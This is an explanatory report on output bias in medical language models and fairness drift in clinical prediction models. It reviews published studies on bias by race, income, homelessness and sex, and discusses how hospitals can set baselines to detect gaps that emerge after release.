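# Bias that appears in medical language models after release, and how monitoring can detect it

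## Bias in a language model's output, and what counts as new

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a vast body of text, that writes new text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Hospitals and clinics use these models to draft visit notes, answer patients' messages, summarise records and suggest care. Sometimes a model writes or recommends something different for a patient who is Black, homeless or uninsured, although the patient's medical needs do not call for it. Such a difference is output bias when it is systematic. Emerging bias is output bias that appears, grows or changes form after a system goes into use, so testing before purchase may miss it.

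### How a model produces an answer, and why answers vary

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a language model generates text. The model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. A separate step, the decoder, picks one token. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

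The decoder often picks the next token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose the model reads a description of a symptom and gives "urgent" a probability of 60% and "routine" 40%. Ten identical requests will then yield "urgent" about six times. Each token also becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one, so a different pick near the start can change the rest of the answer.

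An operator can turn off random token selection by setting the "temperature" to zero. The decoder then always picks the most probable token, but answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition affects the total, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. A hospital may therefore get different drafts for the same request at busy and quiet hours. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* describes the company's test, in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different answers that matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

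This variation is not bias in itself. If a prompt yields "urgent" six times in ten whatever the patient's group, some patients get a worse answer by chance, but no group is at a disadvantage. Because of this variation, comparing one answer about a Black patient with one about a white patient gives only weak evidence for or against bias.

### What hospitals use the models for

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and early February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question on use, 28% used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 28% used it to summarise charts. It drafted replies to patients' messages for 19%, up from 9% in 2024, and helped with diagnosis for 17%. The survey covered AI of every kind, but the tools drafting messages were most likely language models.

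Many visit notes now come from ambient scribes, which record the consultation. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) describes a chain of three programs. Speech recognition turns the sound into words, another program works out who said what, and a language model condenses the result into a draft note. Some health systems began experimenting earlier with language models that draft replies to messages. UC San Diego Health, Stanford Health Care and University of Wisconsin Health were piloting this with GPT-4 in 2023, according to *Centering health equity in large language model deployment* (Singh, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023). The use of language models for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is still underexplored, according to *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026).

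Bias in notes and summaries can cause harm even though, unlike triage, they don't recommend anything. The next clinician reads the note and acts on it, so the harm may occur a week later and in another department.

### What output bias is, and three things it is not

Researchers differ on which differences between groups they count as bias or disparity. *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Rao, Boutrous and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as any systematic difference in performance or output across demographic or clinically relevant groups. This definition is broad enough to include a model that suggests pregnancy tests to women with abdominal pain but not to men. For human care, the US Institute of Medicine committee that produced *Unequal Treatment* (National Academies Press) used a narrower definition. It counted a racial or ethnic difference in the quality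 of care as a disparity only if access, clinical need, patients' preferences and the appropriateness of the treatment did not account for it.

Output bias in a language model can be usefully defined as a systematic difference, not justified by medical need, in what the model writes or recommends for different groups of patients. Recommending a pregnancy test only to patients who could be pregnant is therefore not bias, because medical need explains the difference.

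An error that affects every group equally also doesn't count as bias. Rao and colleagues distinguish bias from hallucination, which is researchers' term for a language model stating something false. A model that invents a drug allergy in 2% of notes for every group is dangerous but not biased. It would be both dangerous and biased if it invented one in 1% of notes for native English speakers and 4% of notes for everyone else.

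Disparities that already exist in human care are harder to separate from output bias. The Institute of Medicine committee cited studies in which Black and Hispanic patients with broken bones were less likely than white patients to receive pain relief in emergency departments, long before language models were used in care. Two decades later, the National Academies' *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024) still describes inequities in access across all inpatient and outpatient settings. A hospital can have such a disparity even if its model treats everyone alike. If the model also reproduces the disparity because it learned from text that reflects it, its output is biased too, even though the disparity began with people. Past clinical decisions are therefore a poor standard for judging a model's output, because a model that copied those pain-relief decisions perfectly would score 100% and still be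 biased.

### Hard cases

Whether a difference in a model's output counts as bias depends on what counts as medical need, which is not always obvious. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models 100 invented clinic cases. Each case had 34 versions, one without social details and 33 that gave the patient a social identity but kept the complaint the same. The models answered four questions about each version, including whether to refer the patient for a mental health assessment. For Black homeless patients, the odds of that referral were 1.63 times those for the version without social details (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 1.99). If the models referred 20% of patients without social details, that odds ratio would mean they referred about 29% of Black homeless patients.

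The difference in referrals is arguably not bias, because it may reflect a difference in how common mental health disorders are. Psychiatric News' *Most People Experiencing Homelessness Have Mental Health Disorders, Study Finds* (2024) gives the share of homeless people worldwide with a mental health disorder as 67%, which is odds of about two to one. Dividing those odds by 1.63, the ratio for referrals, gives odds equivalent to a share of 55%. If fewer than 55% of a comparison group have a disorder, the difference in prevalence is larger than the difference in referrals, and one could argue that the models refer homeless patients too seldom.

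This calculation is rough, because not everyone with a mental disorder needs a new referral. More importantly, the prevalence of mental disorders among homeless patients is a reason to offer them an assessment whatever brings them in, but not to assume that a particular patient's bowel trouble has a mental cause. Need may justify a referral made in addition to the usual tests and endoscopy, but a referral that replaces them is bias. Levartovsky and colleagues singled out the mental health question, rather than those on tests or endoscopy, as the one with substantial and frequent differences, which favours the view that the referrals were additional. But the odds of referral also rose for unemployed patients (1.48), low-income patients (1.49) and Black transgender women (1.50), and the prevalence figure for homeless people does not apply to these groups.

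The case suggests that a difference in output between patient groups is justified when someone can give a clinical reason for it, support that reason with evidence that does not come from the model, and show that it is relevant to the decision. An added offer of screening for homeless patients could meet these conditions, but present evidence does not justify a general tendency to refer poor people with stomach complaints to psychiatry.

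A difference in advice based on insurance is easier to classify. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT sent insured patients with high-risk chest pain to the emergency department, but told uninsured patients to go either there or to a community health centre. Insurance does not change how dangerous the pain is, so the difference is output bias, even if one can defend the cheaper option as considerate. The Institute of Medicine committee would have set insurance aside as a matter of access, which made sense for isolating the effect of race but makes much less sense for advice to someone who may be having a heart attack.

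Other differences have a medical reason that is false. *Same child, different risk* describes a study in which four commercial models repeated debunked race-based medical claims. Rao and colleagues cite race-based estimates of kidney function as an example of what models may inherit from biased guidelines. The medical reason for a difference can therefore be discredited even though the model has not changed.

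### Recommendations, accuracy and wording

The referrals and the chest-pain advice are biased recommendations, because the same case leads to different care. Bias in accuracy means that the output is right less often for one group. This is most likely to be found in the scribe, because speech recognition shows significant accuracy gaps between racial and dialect groups. Ekstrom notes that these findings are about a component and don't prove that finished notes are worse for those patients.

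Bias in wording is a difference in how the model describes or addresses the patient, even when the facts and advice are the same. Singh and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which women are told more often than men that their symptoms are probably psychological in origin. Such a statement may not change the current care plan but may still influence how the next doctor interprets the chart.

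A model can be unbiased in one of these respects and biased in another. For example, a model might err in 10% of triage cases in each of two groups. In one group, every error is to send home a patient who needed a bed, and in the other, every error is to admit a patient who did not. The model is equally accurate for both groups, but its recommendations are biased.

The relevant groups also differ from place to place. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, found bias by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance more often than by education. A hospital that checks only race and sex would miss bias by income and insurance.

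### When bias counts as new

Singh and colleagues use "emergent" for equity risks that arise when people use a model rather than when developers build it. One such risk is that patients who struggle to see a doctor end up using a free chatbot instead. Emerging bias is narrower because it requires the model's outputs to change over time.

Such a change can be described numerically with a fairness gap, which is the value of a measure in one group minus its value in a comparison group. A gap of zero means parity on that measure. In the example below, the measure is the share of patients for whom a model recommends a same-day appointment. The figures are invented and assume that both groups have the same medical needs.

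| Case | Gap at release | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|
| New gap | 0 points | 6 points |
| Widened gap | 2 points | 6 points |
| Moved gap | Appointments 6, pain relief 0 | Appointments 0, pain relief 6 |
| Old gap that nobody had measured | 6 points, unrecorded | 6 points |

Fairness drift is the general term for a change in a fairness gap over time. A gap can open or widen because the provider changed the model, the hospital changed its settings, or the patients and their records changed. A gap that moves from one kind of care to another is the easiest to misread. A hospital that tracked only appointments would see a six-point gap fall to zero and conclude that the bias was gone, while the same patients received too little pain relief. A gap can also move between groups, closing for women and opening for older patients.

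A gap that already existed at release is not emerging bias, even if the hospital only discovers it later. A year after release, this gap and one that has developed since release both measure six points, and data from that later date cannot distinguish them. To tell them apart, the hospital needs a baseline, a measurement of the gap taken at release.

If the gap is new, engineers can look for what changed, and going back to the earlier configuration (the model version with its instructions and settings) may fix it. If the gap has been there since release, going back won't help, and the hospital has to consider every patient since then.

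A baseline has to cover more than the most worrying decision, or it will miss a gap between patient groups that moves to another decision. It also has to use many outputs, because a model's answers vary by chance. A hospital that didn't calculate a baseline at release can still do so later if it kept the original outputs and knows which group each patient belonged to. Rerunning the old model is a less dependable option, because the provider may have withdrawn it.

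Published baselines are scarce. Ekstrom examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of ambient scribes in real use and found none that reported results by language and demographic group. The organisations may have measured this privately, but anyone who later finds a gap between groups in one of those scribes will have no baseline in these evaluations to compare it with.

### An older example: cost in place of need

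Bias also appeared in an earlier kind of health care algorithm, simpler than a language model. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program gave each patient a risk score, and anyone above the 97th percentile was automatically considered for the extra help. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered roughly 200 million people a year.

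The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for white patients, a difference of 26.3%. When the researchers simulated a selection that removed this difference, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

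The program did not use race as an input. Its bias came from predicting the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because poor access and mistrust keep people from getting care. The program therefore underestimated Black patients' needs even when it predicted their costs accurately. Testing it on cost would have missed this bias, since Black and white patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to try a target that combined cost with health, and the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

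This looks like an old gap that nobody had measured, because it seems to come from the algorithm's target, which is chosen when a program is designed. Obermeyer and colleagues had no baseline from release, but they had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, its target and the patients' later health. Even so, their data cannot show how large the gap was when the first hospital started using the program. A hospital that rents a language model from a provider will rarely have that much access, so a measurement at release is its best evidence of when a gap began.

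## What one-time tests of medical language models have found

A hospital that wants to monitor a language model can use published tests to help decide which groups and decisions its baseline should cover. In most of these tests, researchers take a medical case, change only the patient's identity and compare the model's answers. Because each test is run at a single point in time, it can reveal output bias but not emerging bias.

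### Emergency care

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025, is one of the largest of these tests. Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half invented, according to TechTarget. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical facts. One was a control with no social details, and the other 31 gave the patient an identity, such as Black, homeless or high-income. The models returned more than 1.7 million answers. The researchers compared each model's answers with its answers to the control version and with a baseline derived from physicians, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025).

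The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, this pattern appeared in all nine models and remained after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. That is the comparison in the study's abstract, whereas *AI health literacy* compares the rate with that of other groups. If a model recommends unnecessary assessments to all patients, part of the excess over clinical need is not bias.

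UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, a difference that did not match what doctors would recommend. This is output bias, because income has no bearing on whether someone needs a scan. It is harder to say which patients the other differences harm, because an unnecessary invasive procedure is worse care.

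An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), asked nine models four multiple-choice questions about each of 500 invented cases, using 23 identities. All nine gave significantly different answers by identity on whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. Seven did so on where to treat the patient, four on further tests and two on whether the case was urgent.

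The differences also varied greatly in size. On the yes-or-no mental health question, GPT-4o's average score was 0.84 (84 percentage points) higher for homeless patients than for the control, which the paper also expresses as a 73.3% increase. On urgency, the differences for Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients were 0.015 to 0.018 across all models, or fewer than two extra urgent cases per hundred patients. Some of the smallest differences may be due to chance. Nine models and 23 identities give 207 comparisons per question, and about ten of these would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 even if identity made no difference.

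### Diagnoses and care plans

Differences by race were much larger in a test of psychiatric diagnosis. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared 1,152 short cases, half of them clear descriptions of anorexia nervosa and half ambiguous. They asked ten model configurations, two from each of five model families, for the single most likely diagnosis. In the clear cases, almost every answer was anorexia, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed major depression in 24.8% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients (the study's gender-neutral term for Latino and Latina).

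In McCalla and colleagues' study, Black patients received the depression diagnosis 2.5 times as often as white patients. The paper describes them as over six times more likely to receive it, but that figure is an odds ratio. Black patients had higher odds of the diagnosis in all ten configurations, with odds ratios from 2.7 to 11.7.

A clinician could reasonably suspect depression in the ambiguous example that the researchers print, because the patient has flat affect, denies being preoccupied with food or weight and has recently been under stress. The bias is that the answer depends on the patient's race. White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 answers, while white men received one in about half of theirs. A difference this large across ten configurations is surprising, and someone should repeat the test with new cases before relying on it.

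*Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined which topics care plans covered, because a care plan has no single answer to count. GPT-4 wrote plans for a heart patient who insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. It wrote 100 plans for each of 96 combinations of sex, age, income, education and urban or rural residence, 9,600 in all. Two researchers then recorded which of eight themes each plan contained.

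Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than those for high-income patients to include changes to the patient's surroundings. Plans for women were 10% less likely than those for men to cover safety. Plans for elderly patients were 33% more likely to mention pain and medication, but this difference may be justified because age can change what a patient needs.

Two senior cardiology nurses also rated 500 of the plans on a five-point scale. They scored men's plans 0.34 points higher than women's for safety, which fits the theme counts and is fairly large, since safety scores had a standard deviation of 0.47. But contrary to the theme counts, they scored low-income patients' plans 0.33 points higher than middle-income patients' plans for completeness, so a missing theme does not prove that a plan is worse.

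All 9,600 plans come from one scenario. That many repetitions make the estimates precise for this heart patient, but they cannot show whether the same differences would appear for someone with asthma. The study also did not vary race.

### What a review of 38 studies counted

For *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (2025), Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues searched three databases for studies available by late January 2025. They found 1,065 records, kept 38 studies and concluded that bias was pervasive. They cite only four studies that reported no significant bias.

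The nine-in-ten figure can't be used as an estimate of how many medical models are biased. The reviewers warn that several studies carried a moderate risk of selective reporting, and researchers who find a difference have more reason to publish it. The review also counts findings that don't show a model treating patients unequally, such as image generators drawing surgeons as white men. Another is that Gemini recommended strong opioids more often than GPT-4, which is a difference between models.

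The count is more useful for showing what researchers have neglected. The review cites 15 studies on race, ethnicity or gender, but only two on socioeconomic status and one on language. None of the 38 studies directly assessed bias that arises after a model goes into use.

### Pain treatment: a contrary result

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) found very little bias in 24 configurations of 17 models, though pain treatment seems a likely place to find it because the disparity in human care is well documented. They tested every configuration on six new cases, and 17 of the configurations on another 50 from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. Each patient was Black, white, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. The researchers either stated this identity or implied it through the patient's name, and compared the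 answers with those for a white man with the same condition.

Researchers made 1,386 comparisons of pain ratings and opioid decisions. With that many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one. No difference was significant after the correction.

This result is weaker than it looks, because 672 of the 1,386 comparisons could not have been significant after correction. They came from the six new cases, and with only six cases, the test used cannot produce a p-value below 0.031. Correcting for the seven identities in each group of comparisons required the smallest p-value to be at most about 0.007. Young and Matthews acknowledge this and rely mainly on the 50 Q-Pain cases. None of those 714 comparisons would have been significant even if they had corrected for those alone.

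A difference that is not statistically significant may still exist, so the researchers also tested whether they could rule out a meaningful gap. In every comparison of pain ratings, they ruled out a gap of more than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The largest gap in the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. In the Q-Pain cases, 229 of 238 comparisons ruled out a gap of more than ten percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid, but only 170 ruled out a gap of more than five. A ten-point gap would mean that, among 100 Black patients and 100 white patients with the same pain, ten more patients in one group would be offered the drug. The six new cases could not rule out even gaps of about 20 points. Nine of the 17 configurations also offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other patients could hardly be offered one more often.

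Six differences remained significant under a looser correction applied separately to each configuration and outcome. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than the white man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often, which is the opposite of the disparity in human care.

The answers differed far more between models than between patients. One configuration gave the white man the high dose in 6% of its answers and another did so in 93%, although the Q-Pain clinician chose the low dose in all 50 cases. A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect a patient's dose more than the patient's race does, but this difference between models is not bias between patients.

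### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different patient characteristics. Young and Matthews varied race and sex, whereas many of the differences Omar and colleagues found were by homelessness, sexual orientation or income. Young and Matthews also cite a triage test by Jarrett and colleagues, in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use changed patients' priority in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not.

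Study size also matters. A difference of under two percentage points, like the one in urgency, can be statistically significant in hundreds of thousands of answers but would be undetectable in 50 pain cases. This may explain why another pain study reached a different conclusion. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a test of ten models on 1,000 acute pain cases, with 3.4 million answers, in which the models recommended more or stronger opioids for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients. A newsletter summary without effect sizes is weak evidence, but the direction for Black patients matches the six differences that Young and Matthews found, so the two studies' findings may differ mainly in the size of the effect.

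None of this explains the 37-percentage-point gap between Black and white patients in the eating-disorder study. Young and Matthews would have detected a gap that large.

**Model generation.** Young and Matthews suggest that newer training methods have removed the most direct bias. Early tests with Q-Pain found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender, while a 2024 test of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases found no differences by race or sex. But a model's age alone cannot explain why the studies disagree, because the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, offered an opioid to every patient in the pain study's Q-Pain cases, whatever their race or sex, yet showed racial bias in diagnosing depression in the eating-disorder study.

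**The ambiguity of the case** has better support as a factor, because McCalla and colleagues varied it within one study and found racial differences only in the ambiguous cases. When the facts settle the answer, the patient's identity can have little effect. In the Q-Pain cases, the clinical facts explained 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings. But ambiguity isn't enough to produce differences between patients. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the white man the high dose about half the time, so its answer could easily have shifted, yet every other patient's rate was within ten percentage points of his.

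**Kind of decision.** The largest and most consistent differences between groups concern mental health. They appeared when models were asked about mental health assessments, both in emergency cases and in the gastroenterology cases of Levartovsky and colleagues. The eating-disorder study also asked for a psychiatric diagnosis. One plausible reason is that text about mental illness contains more strong associations between groups and diagnoses than text about a broken leg, but none of these studies tested that directly. It still makes sense for a hospital to include mental health referrals in its baseline, even if it bought the model for something else.

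Allowing a model only one answer can turn a slight preference into a large gap in the results. McCalla and colleagues asked for one diagnosis and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0.1. The program divides the model's scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature of 0.1 raises the odds between two answers to the tenth power.

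Suppose a model must choose between anorexia and depression, and its odds of answering "depression" at a temperature of 1 are 0.9 for a white patient and 1.1 for a Black patient. Those odds correspond to probabilities of 47% and 52%, a gap of five percentage points. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds become 0.35 and 2.6, and the probabilities 26% and 72%, a gap of 46 points. At 0.7, the temperature in the pain study, the gap would be about seven points. The larger gap still affects patients whose clinic runs the model at 0.1, and intake software often requires a single category. But it is a poor guide to how a model behaves when it can list several possible diagnoses.

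The wording of a test case can also hide bias. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the cases, and the four models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. A researcher who used only those cases would have found equal treatment because the models were repeating the rating instead of assessing the pain.

In the pain study, six differences for Black patients count as findings within single configurations, but not under the stricter statistical correction for the whole study. The studies of emergency care, eating disorders and nursing plans also applied corrections, so their main results cannot be dismissed for lack of correction.

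A more common problem is treating any changed answer as bias. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a sentence about race and sex to 150 medical exam questions and found that 20.3% of answers changed across six models. Some would have changed anyway, because a model's answers vary even when the request is identical. Also, when a question did not open with the patient's age, the added sentence gave it as 45, even if the question was about a newborn. The researchers call their experiment a stress test.

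Changes may also have no consistent direction. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that changing the patient's characteristics altered the rank of the correct diagnosis in 11 of 19 cases. No group was consistently worse off, although insured patients did better in the two cases where insurance mattered. An average over many cases could show no gap between groups even though such a model is unreliable.

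### What invented cases cannot show about real care

Invented cases can isolate the effect of a patient's identity because every other detail stays the same. In real care, other details often differ along with identity. One patient's record may be brief because a language barrier cut the interview short, and another's may contain a dismissive remark from a previous doctor. A model that responds identically to identical records could still produce worse drafts for both patients, and a test with matched cases would miss this.

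Real records also indicate identity in less obvious ways. Young and Matthews point out that notes seldom open with a description like "a 38-year-old Black woman", and that they did not test cues such as dialect, address or insurance. They also did not use the long records and standing instructions that a hospital's own system would have. Using real cases helps with some of these limitations, but in the emergency study the researchers still assigned the identities.

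These tests also do not show how often a bias would affect patients. The 37-point gap in depression diagnoses applies to cases that the researchers made ambiguous on purpose. If one patient in ten had such a case and the rest were clear, the gap across all patients would be 3.7 points. McCalla and colleagues argue that real patients' cases are often ambiguous, which would make the gap larger than that, but they did not measure how often.

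Finally, the researchers scored what the models wrote, not what clinicians did in response. A clinician may reject an unnecessary psychiatric referral, or accept it because it matches the clinician's own assumptions. The figures cannot show which happens more often, or whether any patient would be harmed.

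## Fairness drift: gaps that open as patients and medical practice change

The best evidence on whether gaps between patient groups grow after a model goes into use comes from conventional prediction models. These take a fixed set of facts about a patient and return one number, such as the risk of dying within 30 days of an operation. Researchers can check these predictions year after year against what happened to the patients, but a visit note drafted by a language model has no comparable outcome to check it against.

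Conventional models differ in how well their performance holds up over time. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, examined two that were running in the record system of Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The performance of the first, which predicted readmission, was stable for most of a four-year period. The second predicted suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, clinicians needed to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. That number rose to 136 in February 2021, when the medical centre started applying the model to a much broader group of patients, though it was still 22 among the original kind of patient.

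Davis and colleagues listed fairness drift as a problem that still needed methods and guidance, and it remains little studied. Most audits evaluate a model at one point in time, according to *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found plenty of work on how models become outdated as patients and coding systems change, but no settled standards for monitoring fairness.

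### How a gap can open while the model stays the same

The simplest cause of fairness drift is a disease becoming more common in one group than in another. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't, in both of two groups. If 10% of each group has the disease, the model flags 17% of each group (80% of the 10% who are ill plus 10% of the 90% who are not).

If the disease rate then doubles to 20% in one group, the model flags 24% of that group and still 17% of the other, which opens a gap of seven percentage points. Flagged patients are also more likely to be ill in the group where the disease rate doubled: 67% of them are, compared with 47% in the other group.

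Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved the general version of this. They assumed that the disease rate changes within each group, but that ill patients have the same mix of symptoms and test results as before, and so do healthy patients. Under that assumption, the model catches the same share of ill patients in each group as before and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones. The share of all patients flagged usually does change, and so does the share of flagged patients who are ill. If the model works equally well in two groups, the share flagged stays equal between them only when the disease rate changes by the same number of percentage points in both.

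The seven-point gap reflects the greater share of patients in that group who need attention, not output bias. A gap of zero would be more worrying. If the disease rate had doubled in one group but the model still flagged 17% of both, with false alarms still at 10%, it would be detecting only 45% of the ill patients in that group instead of 80%. A hospital that monitored only the share flagged would miss this drop because the two groups' rates would still be equal.

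### Ten years of surgical risk predictions

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed fairness gaps for ten years, using records of 1,739,666 operations on about 1.04 million patients at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. They built three models from the 172,345 operations performed in 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They based the design on a risk calculator that the American College of Surgeons offers to surgeons and patients. Each model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and none used race as an input.

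The researchers then ran the unchanged models on every eligible operation from 2014 to 2023 and measured their performance each quarter, by race and by sex. They converted each predicted risk to a yes or no using a fixed threshold (3.7% for pneumonia). They also ran a second version of each model, which they updated whenever its predictions for the whole patient population became unreliable. No surgeon acted on these predictions, so the study does not measure the models' effect on care.

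In the pneumonia model, accuracy (the share of patients classified correctly) fell for both Black and white patients, but it fell faster for Black patients, so the gap between the groups widened. Black patients had started 1.3 percentage points ahead, so they must have lost that lead before a gap could open in favor of white patients. The readmission model lost the most accuracy overall, but its gaps by race stayed stable, which shows that a model can get worse for everyone without treating the groups more unequally.

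The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. Accuracy was 9 to 12.5 percentage points higher for women from the start, so men fell further behind on this measure. But accuracy is a poor measure of how well the models serve each group. Only about 2% of patients developed pneumonia, so accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity, the share of patients without the complication whom the model correctly does not flag. In the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model's accuracy was 80.8% and its specificity 81.0%. The model gave fewer false alarms for women, but the share of pneumonias it detected was also 18 percentage points lower in women than in men, although with so few cases the true difference could be anywhere from 1 to 34 points.

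In the pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between men and women grew while the gap in calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed rates, narrowed over the same years. Calibration stayed steady for women and worsened for men, whose predictions had been slightly better calibrated. A hospital that tracked only the calibration gap would have recorded an improvement, although calibration had not improved for either group.

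By Asiaee and Aryan's proof, a change in complication rates alone would not have changed specificity in any group. Specificity drifted for women and men in all three models, so the records of patients who had no complications must have changed too. One visible change is that heart failure appeared in 9.9% of cases in 2013 and 12.3% in later years, while renal failure rose from 11.5% to 14.6%. Patients may have been sicker, or clinicians may have recorded more diagnoses. Either way, a model that had learned to treat these diagnoses as warning signs would raise more false alarms as they became common among patients who recovered well. This explanation is a guess, since the researchers didn't test causes.

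The study has other limits. The researchers call it exploratory and did not correct for testing many trends, though they used a stricter threshold than usual (p < 0.01). Men had 91% of the operations, and only the Black and white groups had enough patients to compare by race. Still, the study is large and long enough to establish that gaps can open even when nobody changes the model.

### What updating did to the gaps

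Updating the model is the obvious remedy, but in this study it had mixed effects on fairness. Software monitored calibration across all patients together, and when calibration worsened, a statistical procedure chose a conservative correction. Over ten years, this led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model.

| Gap | Without updating | With updating |
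|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved in both groups |
| Accuracy by race, readmission | Stable | Stable |
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
| Accuracy by sex, mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stayed near its starting size, so larger than without updating |

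It is not entirely clear whether updating affected the pneumonia accuracy gap by sex. Davis and colleagues report in their results that it made no difference, but write in their discussion that it relieved some of the drift. The statistical tests (p = 0.73 to 0.75) favour the first account.

The calibration gap between men and women was larger when the model was updated than when it was left alone, because updating helped men more. The researchers think this is probably because there were so many more men. To see how this can happen, suppose a model predicts an average risk of 3% for everyone, when the true rate is 2% for men and 3% for women. If 91% of patients are men, the overall rate is 2.09%, and an update that corrects the average will lower everyone's predicted risk to about that level. The predictions for men are now nearly right, but those for women, which had been exactly right,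 are almost a third too low, and a chart of overall performance would show only the improvement.

The original readmission model had become better over time at catching patients who would return to hospital. Updating it restored its accuracy but reduced the share of readmissions it caught to below the 2013 level, a drop that a chart of accuracy alone would not show.

### Whether language models age in the same way

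A hospital might expect a language model to drift like these surgical models. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argued that it cannot assume so. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A conventional model learns one task from one bounded population, so it always gets worse as patients change.
2. A general language model learns from an enormous body of text, and nobody trains it for a particular clinical task or population. Most clinical work is probably unlike its training data from the start.
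3. When a hospital's patients change, they are therefore not moving away from a population that the model had learned to fit. Hospitals cannot assume that performance will decay for this reason.
4. Many clinical tasks draw on the same few capabilities, such as summarising or translating. Hospitals should therefore monitor each capability across all the tasks that use it.

This argument is about what to assume, and it does not imply that language models are immune to change. Kellogg and colleagues expect performance to vary with prompts, medical knowledge, culture and the setting where a model runs, and they expect that a model "will behave differently across populations in ways that are not necessarily predictable". The version that Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) published in *npj Digital Medicine* keeps the claim about decay in the body of the article but drops it from the abstract.

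Conventional models do not always get worse. The readmission model at Vanderbilt maintained its performance for years. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes decay as a risk rather than a certainty, and cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields deteriorated. The contrast with language models is therefore less sharp, since nobody can assume that a conventional model will decay either.

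A provider's general language model isn't fitted to one population, but the product a clinic uses may be, because developers often tune smaller models on examples from the users they expect. To test what happens when the users differ, Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tuned three small open models on real chatbot conversations from one period, region or type of user, and tested them on requests from another. GPT-4o judged each model's responses against those of a copy tuned on conversations that matched the test requests.

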